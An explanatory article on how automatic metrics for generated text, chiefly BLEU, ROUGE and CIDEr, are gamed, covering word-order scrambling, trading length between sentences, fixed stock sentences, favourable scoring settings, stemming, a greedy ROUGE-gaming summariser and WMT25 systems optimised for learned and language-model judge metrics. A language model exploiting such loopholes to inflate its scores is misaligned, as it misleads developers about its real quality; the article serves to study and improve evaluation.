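# Gaming automatic metrics for generated text, and what more lenient matching changes

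## What automatic text metrics measure and what it means to game one

An automatic text metric is a program that scores machine-written text. Developers use such metrics on translations, summaries, image captions and other text that has no single right answer. The classic metrics count how much wording the machine's text shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 package for summaries, both work this way. Developers use the score in place of a human opinion of the text, but the two can differ, especially once someone sets out to raise the score.

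### Why developers use a program instead of people

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, a paper that introduced a caption metric of the same name, gave the usual reasons for wanting a program: studies with people cost a lot, take a long time and are hard to reproduce. Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, reported how large the last problem is. At the 2007 meeting of WMT, then a workshop and now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, annotators rated on a five-point scale how much of a human translation's meaning a machine translation expressed. Two annotators gave the same rating 38% of the time, where chance alone would produce 20%. The kappa coefficient corrects for chance:

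$$K = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here P(A) is the actual rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It rose to 0.37 when annotators ranked translations against each other instead. When annotators rated the same translation a second time, they repeated their own rating only 57% of the time.

A program, by contrast, nearly always gives the same text the same score, and takes a fraction of a second. This matters most during development, when a translation system produces many nearly identical outputs and a small change to the system may alter the text so slightly that people barely notice. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) cites a count in which up to 60% of text generation research from 2012 to 2015 relied on automatic metrics.

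### Counting overlap by hand

The machine-written text is the candidate, and the text by a person is the reference. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. Take an invented pair:

- Reference: *a man is fishing from a small boat*
- Candidate: *a man is fishing in a boat*

The candidate has seven words, and six of them match words in the reference (*a* twice, *man*, *is*, *fishing*, *boat*). Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, so for single words it is 6/7, or 0.86. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. The reference has eight words, and the candidate lacks *from* and *small*, so recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

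Pairs of neighbouring words give lower figures. The candidate has six pairs, of which *a man*, *man is* and *is fishing* occur in the reference, so precision is 3/6. The reference has seven pairs, so recall is 3/7. Longer n-grams are a stricter test because the words must also match in order.

BLEU is based on precision and ROUGE mainly on recall. Either measure is easy to game on its own. The one-word candidate *boat* has a precision of 1, and any candidate that contains every word of the reference has a recall of 1, no matter what else it includes. Practical metrics therefore correct for length or combine the two measures, but the calculation still doesn't use the photograph or the meaning of the sentence.

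### How researchers validate a metric

Whether such a count says anything about quality is an empirical matter, and researchers answer it with a correlation. They take the outputs of existing systems, ask people to rate them, compute the metric on the same outputs and check whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For N systems with metric scores x and human scores y, the common measure is Pearson's coefficient:

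$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and around 0 when the two have no linear relation.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, ran this check on the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, a competition between systems that describe photographs. They used the 15 entries plus a set of captions by people. SPICE is their own metric, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. Meteor, also in the comparison, is an overlap metric that credits stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as identical words. The correlations with three of the human measures were:

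| Metric | Share of captions at least as good as a person's | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (n-grams up to four words) | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Meteor | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

How well a metric agrees with human judges depends on what the judges are asked. BLEU-4 rises with ratings of correctness, falls with ratings of detail and is almost unrelated to ratings of overall quality. These estimates are all rough because they rest on only sixteen data points. SPICE may also have had an advantage because entrants could compute BLEU, ROUGE, Meteor and CIDEr scores while they built their systems, but could not optimize for SPICE, which did not exist yet.

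Metrics agree with human judges less closely on single texts than on whole systems. Anderson and colleagues tested individual captions from another dataset, using a coefficient that compares the order of pairs, and found 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.42 for Meteor, while human judges reached 0.73 with one another. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* reports that metrics for other kinds of generated text are also reasonable for whole systems but unreliable for single sentences. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) reports that the coefficient also varies with the subject matter, the type of system, the language pair and a few outliers.

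*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed how researchers use metrics and listed, among other shortcomings, that some don't check whether the metrics correlate with human judgments. But correlation remains the standard. WMT (2026) ranks the submissions to its 2026 metrics competition by how well their scores correlate with human ones, both for single segments and for the whole test set.

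### Why a good correlation says little about text made for the score

Even a correlation of 0.9 describes only the outputs in the sample. In ordinary output, overlap and quality have a common cause. A captioning system that correctly detects a man and a boat will usually write *man* and *boat*, which improves the caption and also matches the reference. When a developer selects text for its overlap, that cause may be absent, because there may be easier ways to include the matching words. The resulting text may be unlike anything in the sample. A validation set that contains no sentence like *boat boat boat* gives no information about the score such a sentence would get.

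CIDEr provides an example. Vedantam and colleagues found that in some cases the basic version gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words the system was confident of. They designed a second version, CIDEr-D, which penalises differences in length and gives no credit for repetitions beyond the number in the reference. On ordinary captions the two versions produce nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A validation study on ordinary captions would therefore have trouble telling the version with the loophole from the version without it. (The case for CIDEr-D's greater robustness rests on the design of its formula.)

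In a larger and more recent case, the organisers of WMT's main translation competition released a provisional ranking of the entries in August 2025. For most languages they averaged several metrics, some of which were neural networks trained on human ratings and others language models prompted to grade translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that some entrants had optimised their systems for these same metrics, which could inflate their scores. The organisers used averaging to reduce this problem, but conceded that it gave limited protection because different learned metrics often give correlated scores.

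The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges then placed it considerably below the best systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that human judges would evaluate all submissions except obviously broken ones.

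### What counts as gaming

Many caption researchers take their definition of gaming from *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), which describes the dataset and scoring server behind the captioning challenge. The paper uses "gaming" to describe cases where an automatic metric tends to score a sentence highly but people judge it to be poor. Taken literally, this would cover any overestimate, including accidental ones. For questions about optimisation, it is more useful to define gaming slightly more narrowly, as raising a metric's score in ways that people do not judge to be improvements.

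Automatic metrics make errors even when no one is trying to raise the score. Anderson and colleagues give two captions from the COCO dataset, *A young girl standing on top of a tennis court* and *A giraffe standing on top of a green field*. With the first as reference, the second has a single-word precision of 6/9 and a recall of 6/10, mostly because both contain *standing on top of a*. Errors of this kind add noise, some of which averages out over thousands of captions. Under optimisation, the noise stops averaging out because the process keeps selecting the errors that raise the score.

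Real improvement raises the score too. If a developer repairs a translation system that used to drop verbs, its output will share more words with the references and people will like it better. The score alone can't distinguish this from gaming, so people have to judge the output before and after the change. Chen and colleagues planned human studies to learn whether later systems were improving or "merely over fitting to a specific metric".

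Many gains are probably a mixture of real improvement and gaming. Shy-hunyuan-MT also performed best among the systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness, so its high automatic scores reflected some real quality. The gap between its two rankings doesn't prove gaming, since a metric can score a system wrongly even when nobody optimised the system against it.

The definition also depends on which human judgment is used. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that the caption people choose as "better" is often not the one most similar to what people write when asked to describe the picture, and that judges often favour longer sentences. A change that makes captions more typical and less detailed could therefore count as an improvement if the standard is similarity to human descriptions, but as gaming if the standard is which caption people prefer.

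*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that developers may game a metric without knowing it when they use it as the training objective.

### How pressure reaches a metric

In the simplest case, a person studies the metric's formula and writes text, or a rule for producing text, that exploits it. A developer can also tune a translation system's few parameters, such as the weight it gives to fluency, until its output scores highest on the chosen metric. A neural model can be trained directly on the score, which adjusts millions of internal weights to raise it. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged, generate many candidates for one input and keep the one with the best score. This last method compares single outputs, where the metric's correlation with human judgment is weakest.

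### Missed matches and false matches

Exact matching counts two words as the same only if they are spelled the same. Consider a second candidate for the fishing picture, *one person fishes from a little boat*. It is a fair description, but only *from*, *a* and *boat* match the reference. Its precision is 3/7 and its recall 3/8, half the first candidate's figures. *Fishes* and *little* are missed matches, correct wordings that earn no credit. Anderson and colleagues found a more extreme case, two human-written captions for the same image that share no words: *A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies* and *The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it*.

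Chen and colleagues measured how much this variety lowers scores. They collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. These captions got a BLEU-4 score of 0.217 against five references per image and 0.471 against forty, out of a maximum of 1. The scores fall short partly because people describe different things in the picture and partly because they use different words for the same thing. Using more references reduces the problem but requires people to write more captions.

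Lenient matching is the easier remedy. It gives credit for shared stems, listed synonyms or listed paraphrases as well as exact matches. *Fishes* then matches *fishing* and *little* matches *small*, and the second candidate rises to 5/7 and 5/8. But leniency can also reward errors. Exact matching gives *a man is fished from a small boat* seven words out of eight. A metric that reduces *fished* and *fishing* to *fish* gives it eight out of eight, a perfect score for single words, although the man is now being caught instead of fishing. The credit for *fished* is a false match, which is a wrong or worse wording that the metric credits. Exact matching has false matches too, as the giraffe example shows, but leniency can add new ones. Vedantam and colleagues removed stemming from CIDEr-D because they were worried about wrong word forms, and this was the first of their defences against gaming.

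Lenient matching reduces missed matches but may increase false ones, and these two errors have different effects on a system optimised for the metric. Missed matches push the system to replace a good wording with one that a reference is likely to contain, which is often also good, whereas false matches can push it towards a bad wording. False matches may be rare enough in ordinary output for leniency to improve the metric's correlation with human judgment, but the same leniency could still give an optimiser more to exploit. Whether it does depends on how easily the system can produce those false matches and whether they score higher than writing the sentence correctly.

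## How exact word matching is exploited

BLEU and ROUGE both correct the raw count of shared words, and each correction blocks a particular trick. Most of the exploits researchers have described since rely on what the corrections don't check.

### The parts of BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from plain precision and its most obvious failure. Take the candidate *the the the the the the the* and the reference *The cat is on the mat*. Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, which means that a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. *The* occurs twice, and the precision drops to 2/7. For n-grams of length n, the clipped precision over a whole test set is

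$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where C runs over the candidates and g over the n-grams in each one.

Clipping blocks repetition, but a very short candidate such as *of the* can still have perfect precision. Recall would be the natural remedy, but Papineni and colleagues wanted to use several references for each sentence, and a good translation follows only one of their alternative wordings. If the references are *I always do*, *I invariably do* and *I perpetually do*, then *I always invariably perpetually do* has the best recall and is a bad translation. They used a brevity penalty instead. Let c be the total length of all the candidates, and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the candidate. Then

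$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

If *of the* were the only candidate and its closest reference had 16 words, the penalty would divide its score by about 1,100.

The exponential of averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions. It is zero if any of them is zero, so a jumble of correct words scores zero unless at least one run of four words matches somewhere in the test set. The candidate from the fishing picture, *a man is fishing in a boat*, has precisions of 6/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4 against *a man is fishing from a small boat*, and their geometric mean is 0.45. BLEU multiplies this mean by 0.87 because the candidate is one word shorter than the reference, which gives a score of 0.39.

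### Scrambled sentences

BLEU records that an n-gram matches, but not where in the sentence it stands. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. Cut the fishing candidate at every pair of neighbouring words that doesn't occur in the reference:

*a man is fishing | in | a | boat*

A matching run of three or four words is made up of matching pairs, so it lies inside one of these pieces. Reordering the pieces therefore destroys no match of any length. *In boat a man is fishing a* has the same four precisions, length and score (0.39) as the original.

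A sentence of k words has k − 1 neighbouring pairs. If b of them match, cutting between the words of the other k − 1 − b pairs leaves k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. The fishing candidate has seven words and three matching pairs, so there are 4! = 24 orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues applied the formula to a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks with 10 matching pairs and got 8! = 40,320. For one system in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, some sentences had more than 10⁷³ orders.

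As a translation gets closer to a reference, there are fewer ways to reorder it while keeping its matching word pairs together, and a perfect match has only one order. The problem is smaller for modern systems because they are much better than those of 2005. But a good translation that uses different words from the reference also has few matching pairs. *One person fishes from a little boat* has just one matching pair, so it can be arranged in 720 orders.

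When two word orders score equally, optimising the metric does not favour the readable one. Reordering can also raise the score if it happens to create extra matches, as Callison-Burch and colleagues mention in a footnote. For example, *from his small boat a man is fishing*, an invented candidate for the same picture, is a correct sentence and scores 0.43. The same eight words score 0.59 when rearranged as *his a man is fishing from small boat*, because *fishing from* is now a matching pair and longer runs match as well. A system that searched for the best-scoring order would therefore prefer the nonsensical version to the correct one.

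Unmatched words can also change without affecting the score. In the fishing candidate, *in* matches nothing, so *a man is fishing without a boat* scores the same. Callison-Burch and colleagues replaced two unmatched words in their example with *black* and *helicopters*, and the score stayed the same. When there are several references, a candidate can also combine pieces from different ones. The same researchers built a sentence this way that scores as well as the real machine translation. It begins *was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him*, where *take* and *carry* come from two translations of the same word.

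### Trading length between sentences

Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for comparing versions of one system. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues found exploits in such comparisons too, all of which they had encountered in their own development work. These exploits are possible because BLEU adds up lengths over the whole test set before it applies its brevity penalty. Papineni and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a penalty for each sentence would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. But it also lets a system write 18 words for one 10-word reference and 2 words for another without incurring a brevity penalty.

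Such a trade raises the score because the precisions are pooled as well. All n-grams in the output enter the same denominator, so a system scores best by writing a lot where matches are likely and little where they are not. Chiang and colleagues translated Arabic newswire, the easier material, and Arabic weblogs. They compared one system tuned on a mixture of both with two systems tuned separately. BLEU scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the figures in brackets are the length of the output relative to the references.

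| Test documents | One mixed system | Separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 (1.14) | 51.1 (0.98) |
| Weblogs | 16.3 (0.87) | 16.8 (0.95) |
| Both together | 31.5 (0.97) | 30.4 (0.96) |

The mixed system scores worse on newswire and weblogs separately but better on the two combined. Overall length is almost the same in both columns, and the brevity penalty accounts for only about 0.3 of the 1.1-point difference. Most of the gain comes from moving words from the weblogs to the newswire. Nobody designed the mixed system to do this. Human translators had used more English words per Arabic word for weblogs than for newswire, so a system that was equally wordy on both ended up with the higher-scoring distribution.

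Length trading can even make a statistical test contradict itself. To test whether a new system was significantly better than an old one, some researchers replaced the old system's sentences with the new system's, one at a time, and counted how often BLEU rose. Chiang and colleagues applied this test to two versions of a system, one with output slightly too long overall and one with output slightly too short. Each version came out significantly better than the other, because a short sentence placed in the long output incurs no brevity penalty, while a long sentence placed in the short output reduces the penalty.

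Chiang and colleagues then let a Chinese-English system delete words from the input. It deleted 7.7% of the words, and BLEU rose from 39.3 to 40.1. In a sentence about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment, the system left out *urban construction*, which it had previously translated correctly. Some deletions are legitimate, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, and a less complete translation may be more fluent. To separate these benefits from the loophole, they built a version that had to either delete a whole sentence or keep all of it. It dropped 8.6% of the test input and scored 39.1, with no significant loss.

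Their remedy was a strict brevity penalty, under which the surplus words of one sentence no longer count towards the length of another:

$$BP_{\text{strict}} = \exp\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\sum_i \min(|c_i|, |r_i|)}\right)$$

Here |cᵢ| and |rᵢ| are the lengths of the i-th candidate and its reference. In the example with 18 and 2 words, only 12 of the 20 words count, and the penalty becomes 0.51. Under the strict version, the system scored 36.9 without deleting sentences and 34.5 when it deleted them. When Chiang and colleagues tuned the system again on the strict metric, it deleted no test sentences. *Introduction to China’s CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Chinese evaluation adopted the strict version as one of its two new metrics.

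### What ROUGE changes

Lin, in *ROUGE*, described a family of measures for summaries, where the main worry is that a system leaves out important content. ROUGE-N is the recall of n-grams:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{Count}(g)}$$

Recall R divides the number of matched n-grams by the total number in the human-written references. A very short summary, or one with deleted sentences, misses most of the reference n-grams and scores badly. Padding doesn't lower the score, because the candidate's length isn't in the formula. The evaluations that Lin used limited padding by asking for summaries of a set length, from about 10 to 400 words. Researchers now mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is 2PR/(P + R). In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) scored Lead-3, a trivial summariser that copies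 the first three sentences of a news article. Its ROUGE-1 recall was 10.88 points higher than its ROUGE-1 F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

ROUGE-2, the version for word pairs, is as open to scrambling as BLEU. Lin's own example has the reference *police killed the gunman*. The candidates *police kill the gunman* and *the gunman kill police* each share one pair with it, *the gunman*, and get the same ROUGE-2 score although they accuse different people. ROUGE-L was designed to tell them apart. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

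$$R = \frac{LCS}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

where β sets the weight of recall and is 1 for F1. The first candidate shares *police … the gunman* and scores 0.75. The second shares only *the gunman*, because *police* comes too late, and scores 0.5.

ROUGE-L prevents much of the scrambling but allows extra words between the matching ones. *Police never killed the gunman* contains the whole reference in the right order and scores 0.89, more than the candidate whose only fault is a wrong tense. Lin pointed out that the measure doesn't distinguish four matching words in a row from four scattered ones, and offered a weighted version, ROUGE-W, that does.

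For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the candidate and combines the words found. If one candidate sentence contains the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another contains the first, third and fifth, the combined recall is 4/5. The summary can get this score even if none of its sentences expresses the meaning of the reference sentence. Common words such as *the* and *of* are easy to match this way, and longer texts contain more of them.

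### One sentence for every input

If matching common words earns so much credit, a system might score well without using its input. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by searching the training data of several tasks for a single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score as the answer to every test item. Each cell below gives the fixed sentence's score, then the score of the strongest system in their comparison.

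| Task | Fixed sentence | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions (MSVD) | *A man is playing* | 30.6 / 47.9 | 59.7 / 71.5 | 0.15 / 0.78 |
| Chinese video captions (VATEX) | *In a room, a man in black is dancing* (translated) | 21.7 / 32.6 | 48.6 / 56.7 | 0.06 / 0.64 |
| Photograph captions (COCO) | *A pizza is sitting on top of a table* | 9.1 / 34.4 | 34.8 / 55.5 | 0.07 / 1.06 |
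| Conversation (DailyDialog) | *Where do you want to go?* | 3.8 / 6.2 | 24.3 / 32.9 | 0.04 / 0.10 |

On MSVD, *A man is playing* gets almost two thirds of the BLEU score of a strong system. It works well because it is unfinished, so the same four words can match the start of a caption about a guitar, a piano or a game of football. MSVD also has up to 41 human captions per video, which gives the sentence many chances to match, and probably at least one of them is short enough to avoid the brevity penalty. Caglayan and colleagues chose the sentences using the test references, which an honest developer wouldn't have, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a weak system would get by accident. The trick works much less well on COCO.

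The result for conversation comes closest to a competitive score. Good replies to the same remark can differ completely, so real systems also match the references badly, and a stock question scores not far below them. Since even good replies can score low, overlap scores are almost useless for open-ended answers, even when nobody tries to game them.

A system can raise its expected precision by adding frequent n-grams. Suppose it has written t n-grams so far and m of them match the reference. Adding one more, with a probability q of matching, gives an expected precision of (m + q)/(t + 1), which exceeds m/t exactly when q is greater than m/t. For four-word sequences, m/t is often low, so a stock phrase with a modest chance of occurring in the reference can raise expected precision, whether or not the system has identified what is in the picture. A rare, specific phrase has a comparable chance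 of matching only if the system has identified the right thing and words it as the reference does.

Exact matching counts every match equally, however little the word contributes to the meaning. Caglayan and colleagues treated a set of human COCO captions as a system's output and replaced chosen words with a meaningless token. Replacing *people* everywhere lowered BLEU from 19.95 to 19.53, while replacing *a*, which makes up 16.7% of all the words, lowered it to 9.20. Replacing the same share of the text at random among content words should damage the meaning far more, but it lowered BLEU only to 13.63. Changing every *woman* to *man* lowered it by about a third of a point.

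The fixed sentences in the table do worst on CIDEr, which gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the captions. *A man is playing* gets a fifth of the strong system's CIDEr score. This weighting directly reduces the credit that fixed sentences earn from common n-grams, whereas BLEU's corrections address repetition and length.

### Raising the score without changing the text

The easiest exploit is to change the scoring settings without touching the text. ROUGE has many settings, and Grusky's review of 2,834 papers that report ROUGE scores found that only 5% list them. In tests with the Lead-3 baseline, the common option of reducing words to their stems before counting changed ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points, while the average gap between the five leading summarisers on the same news dataset was 0.50.

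Some published comparisons mix such settings. The summariser PEGASUS scored 0.65 ROUGE-1 points higher than T5, but it appears that PEGASUS was scored with stemming and T5 without it. If stemming raised PEGASUS's score about as much as it raised Lead-3's, T5 would score higher when both were evaluated the same way.

Faulty software has larger effects. Grusky tested 17 packages against Lin's original program and found scoring errors in all but one. The programmers of the package most used for image captions confused two settings, so it weights recall more heavily than precision. This inflates the scores in hundreds of papers. Comparisons within captioning suffer little because everyone shares the error, but the scores can't be compared with those from other software.

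Grusky scored Lead-3 with a popular but faulty package in its default configuration. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from the correct 40.34 to 73.89, far above the best published system's 47.78, and its ROUGE-2 score rose from 17.55 to 55.80. The scores were inflated because the package treats every character as a word, and any two English texts have most of their letters in common. For example, *boat* and *coat* should not match at all, but the package matches three of their four letters.

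This is an extreme case, and a reviewer might well notice a jump of 26 points in the record, but a gain of one or two points from a favourable setting looks like ordinary progress. A researcher can also get such a gain without intending to cheat, by installing one package instead of another.

### Correct rewordings score badly

Exact matching also misses correct captions that are worded differently from the reference. *One person fishes from a little boat* shares no three consecutive words with the reference for the fishing picture, so it gets a BLEU score of 0 when scored on its own. The incorrect caption *A man is fishing without a boat* gets 0.39.

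Papineni and colleagues knew about such cases and gave the example of a system that writes *East Asian economy* when all the references have *economy of East Asia*. They argued that the effect cancels out when systems are compared, because BLEU treats every system alike and several translators with different styles supply the references. In practice there is often just one translator. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) noted that popular evaluation campaigns such as WMT provided a single reference.

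The effect also cancels out only if it lowers all systems' scores equally, and in the 2005 NIST evaluation it didn't. Human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic-English entries first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. People who knew only English had helped produce it by choosing between machine translations of phrases and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic, and developers had tuned most of them on BLEU. In one sentence, the human-assisted entry had *will not attend* where the reference had *would boycott*, and *interfering* where it had *meddling*. Two judges gave this translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning, but gave 3 and 2 to a rival translation that had about as many matches and left out the boycott. BLEU explained 87% of the variation in the ratings for meaning (R² = 0.87) when the human-assisted entry was excluded, but only 14% when it was included.

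A system optimised for exact matching therefore scores higher if it guesses the reference's wording. Suppose that 70% of people would write *small boat* and 30% *little boat*, and that both are equally good. A system that always writes *small* matches a random reference 70% of the time. One that varies its wording as people do matches 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The metric favours the first system, although its individual sentences are no better and its vocabulary is poorer.

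This may partly explain why machines outscored people on BLEU in all four comparisons that Caglayan and colleagues made. They scored each set of human references against the remaining sets, then scored a system against the same number of sets. On COCO photographs, people got 19.5 and the system 30.3. On a Chinese-English translation test, people got 38.2 and Google Translate 41.8. People also choose different things to mention in captions, which lowers the human scores further. Translators of the same sentence have much less choice of content, but they still scored lower than the machine.

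## How scoring word stems changes what pays

Many correct wordings that exact matching misses differ from the reference only in a word's ending, as *fishes* does from *fishing*. Stemming, the mildest form of lenient matching, handles these cases by cutting each word down to a stem and counting matching stems. ROUGE offers stemming as an option, and the first version of CIDEr always used it.

### How a stemmer works

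ROUGE uses a stemmer that Martin Porter developed in 1979 for document search. *The Porter Stemming Algorithm* (Porter, 2006) describes it as a process that removes the more common endings from English words. It follows rules and has no dictionary. Stanford NLP's *Stemming and lemmatization* explains that it applies these rules in five consecutive phases. An early rule removes a final *s*, turning *cats* into *cat*. A later one removes *-ement* if enough of the word remains, so it shortens *replacement* to *replac* but leaves *cement* alone. A stem doesn't have to be a real word, because the scorer only compares stems with each other.

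Three invented pairs show how matching word stems changes a score. The last two columns give the share of the reference's words that the scorer matches in the candidate.

| Reference | Candidate | Exact | Stemmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *no parking for cars* | *no car parking* | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| *police killed the gunman* | *police kills the gunman* | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| *the university is expanding* | *the universe is expanding* | 3/4 | 4/4 |

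Merging *car* with *cars* is harmless here and corrects a missed match. Merging *killed* with *kills* hides a grammatical error, and merging *university* with *universe* joins two largely unrelated words. A user complained to Porter's mailing list that the stemmer reduces both of those words, and *universal*, to *univers*. Porter (2011) agreed in *Bad Stem*, but added that he was trying to change his stemmers as little as possible. Stanford NLP gives a longer list in which *operating*, *operation*, *operatives* and *operational* all become *oper*. The rules also fail to merge some related words, such as *man* and *men*.

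A more careful tool, a lemmatizer, uses a vocabulary and grammatical analysis to find each word's dictionary form. It would keep *universe* and *university* apart but still merge *killed* with *kills*. Better software can therefore remove most of the absurd matches, but not those between inflected forms of the same word, which the method is meant to produce.

### Endings stop earning credit

With stemming on, choosing the right plural, tense or verb agreement doesn't raise a system's score. *Police killing the gunman* scores as well as *police killed the gunman*, and so does the ungrammatical version in the table. Matching longer sequences doesn't separate them either. For *police kills the gunman*, stemming raises ROUGE-2 recall from 1/3 to 3/3 and ROUGE-L from 0.75 to 1. Some of the lost distinctions matter a good deal to a reader, such as the one between *the gunman is killed* and *the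 gunman is killing*, which have the same stems.

Scoring stems can reward bad writing when correct endings use up limited space. Without a length limit, a wrong ending scores no better than the right one, and most systems have some component that favours fluent text. But summarisation contests often limit length in bytes, which for plain English text means characters. The invented headline *governments postponed elections* has 31 characters, while *Government postpone election* has 28 and the same stems. A system could even write *govern postpon elect*, in 20 characters, and still get full credit. It can then use the space it saves for more words, each of which is another chance of a match.

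### A summariser built to exploit ROUGE

Sjöbergh (2007), in *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool*, built a summariser to game ROUGE. It starts with a Markov model of the source text, which records which words follow which, and how often. It then greedily chains frequent word pairs into a summary, without planning ahead or checking that the result makes sense. The output might look like *the prime minister said the government of the united states said* (an invented example). Words and pairs that are frequent in the source have a good chance of appearing in a human summary of it, so the chain collects matches.

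Sjöbergh tested the method on 114 documents from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a NIST-sponsored evaluation of summarisers. When ROUGE compared word stems, he stripped inflections from the output to save bytes. ROUGE figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Greedy summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall, exact matching | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| ROUGE-1 recall, stemmed | 43.9 | 42.6 |
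| ROUGE-1 precision, stemmed | 30.8 | 42.6 |
| Readers' overall rating, out of 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The greedy summaries scored higher than the human ones on recall in both settings, but readers thought them close to worthless. The score of 1.2 is for the most readable version of the output, so the stripped text would probably score lower.

A method can adapt its output to whatever the scorer ignores. When the scorer ignored word endings, Sjöbergh removed them, and his method still scored higher than people. He describes it as adaptable to different ROUGE settings in general.

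Stemming changed the scores little. The human summaries gained 2.3 points from it with no change to their wording, which is comparable to the 1.68 points it added to Grusky's Lead-3 baseline. The greedy summaries gained 2.7, so their lead over the human ones grew from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Even if all of that extra 0.4 came from exploiting the stemmer, most of the lead already existed under exact matching, so switching stemming off would have done little to stop this summariser.

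The precision figure suggests a better explanation, which is that the greedy summaries had roughly 1.4 words for every word in the references. Recall divides the number of matches by the reference's length and precision divides it by the candidate's, so the ratio of the two (43.9/30.8) gives the candidate's length relative to the reference. The greedy summaries presumably fitted in the extra words by using short ones, both common words that are naturally short and words that had lost their endings. The extra words don't lower recall, but they do lower F1, which would be about 36 for the greedy summaries and 42.6 for the human ones.

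### Stop words and precision make more difference

Two other ROUGE settings, removing stop words (very common words such as *the* and *of*) before counting and reporting precision instead of recall, should matter more than stemming if the exploit depends on short, frequent words and on a score that ignores surplus words.

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, compared every combination of the package's settings on the DUC 2004 data. Her human score for each summariser was the average of two ratings, one for how much of a reference summary's content it covered and one for linguistic quality. These are the correlations for ROUGE-1, averaged over summaries:

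| Setting | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.470 | 0.637 | 0.720 |
| Stemmed | 0.459 | 0.630 | 0.714 |
| Stop words removed | 0.604 | 0.656 | 0.704 |
| Both | 0.595 | 0.649 | 0.698 |

For single words, stemming lowered the correlation by about 0.01 in every case, which is too little to matter. Removing stop words raised the correlation for recall by 0.13. Switching from recall to precision raised it by 0.25, and removing stop words as well added nothing further. For word pairs, stemming also made little difference, raising the correlation slightly for precision and lowering it slightly for recall. Of the ROUGE versions Graham tested, ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words had the highest correlation, at 0.786, against 0.783 without stemming.

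These settings can change which system ranks first. Other researchers had ranked twelve summarisers by median ROUGE-2 recall, with stop words left in. When Graham rescored them with the version of ROUGE she found best, the system that had been fourth came first. Both rankings used stemming, so stemming can't account for the change.

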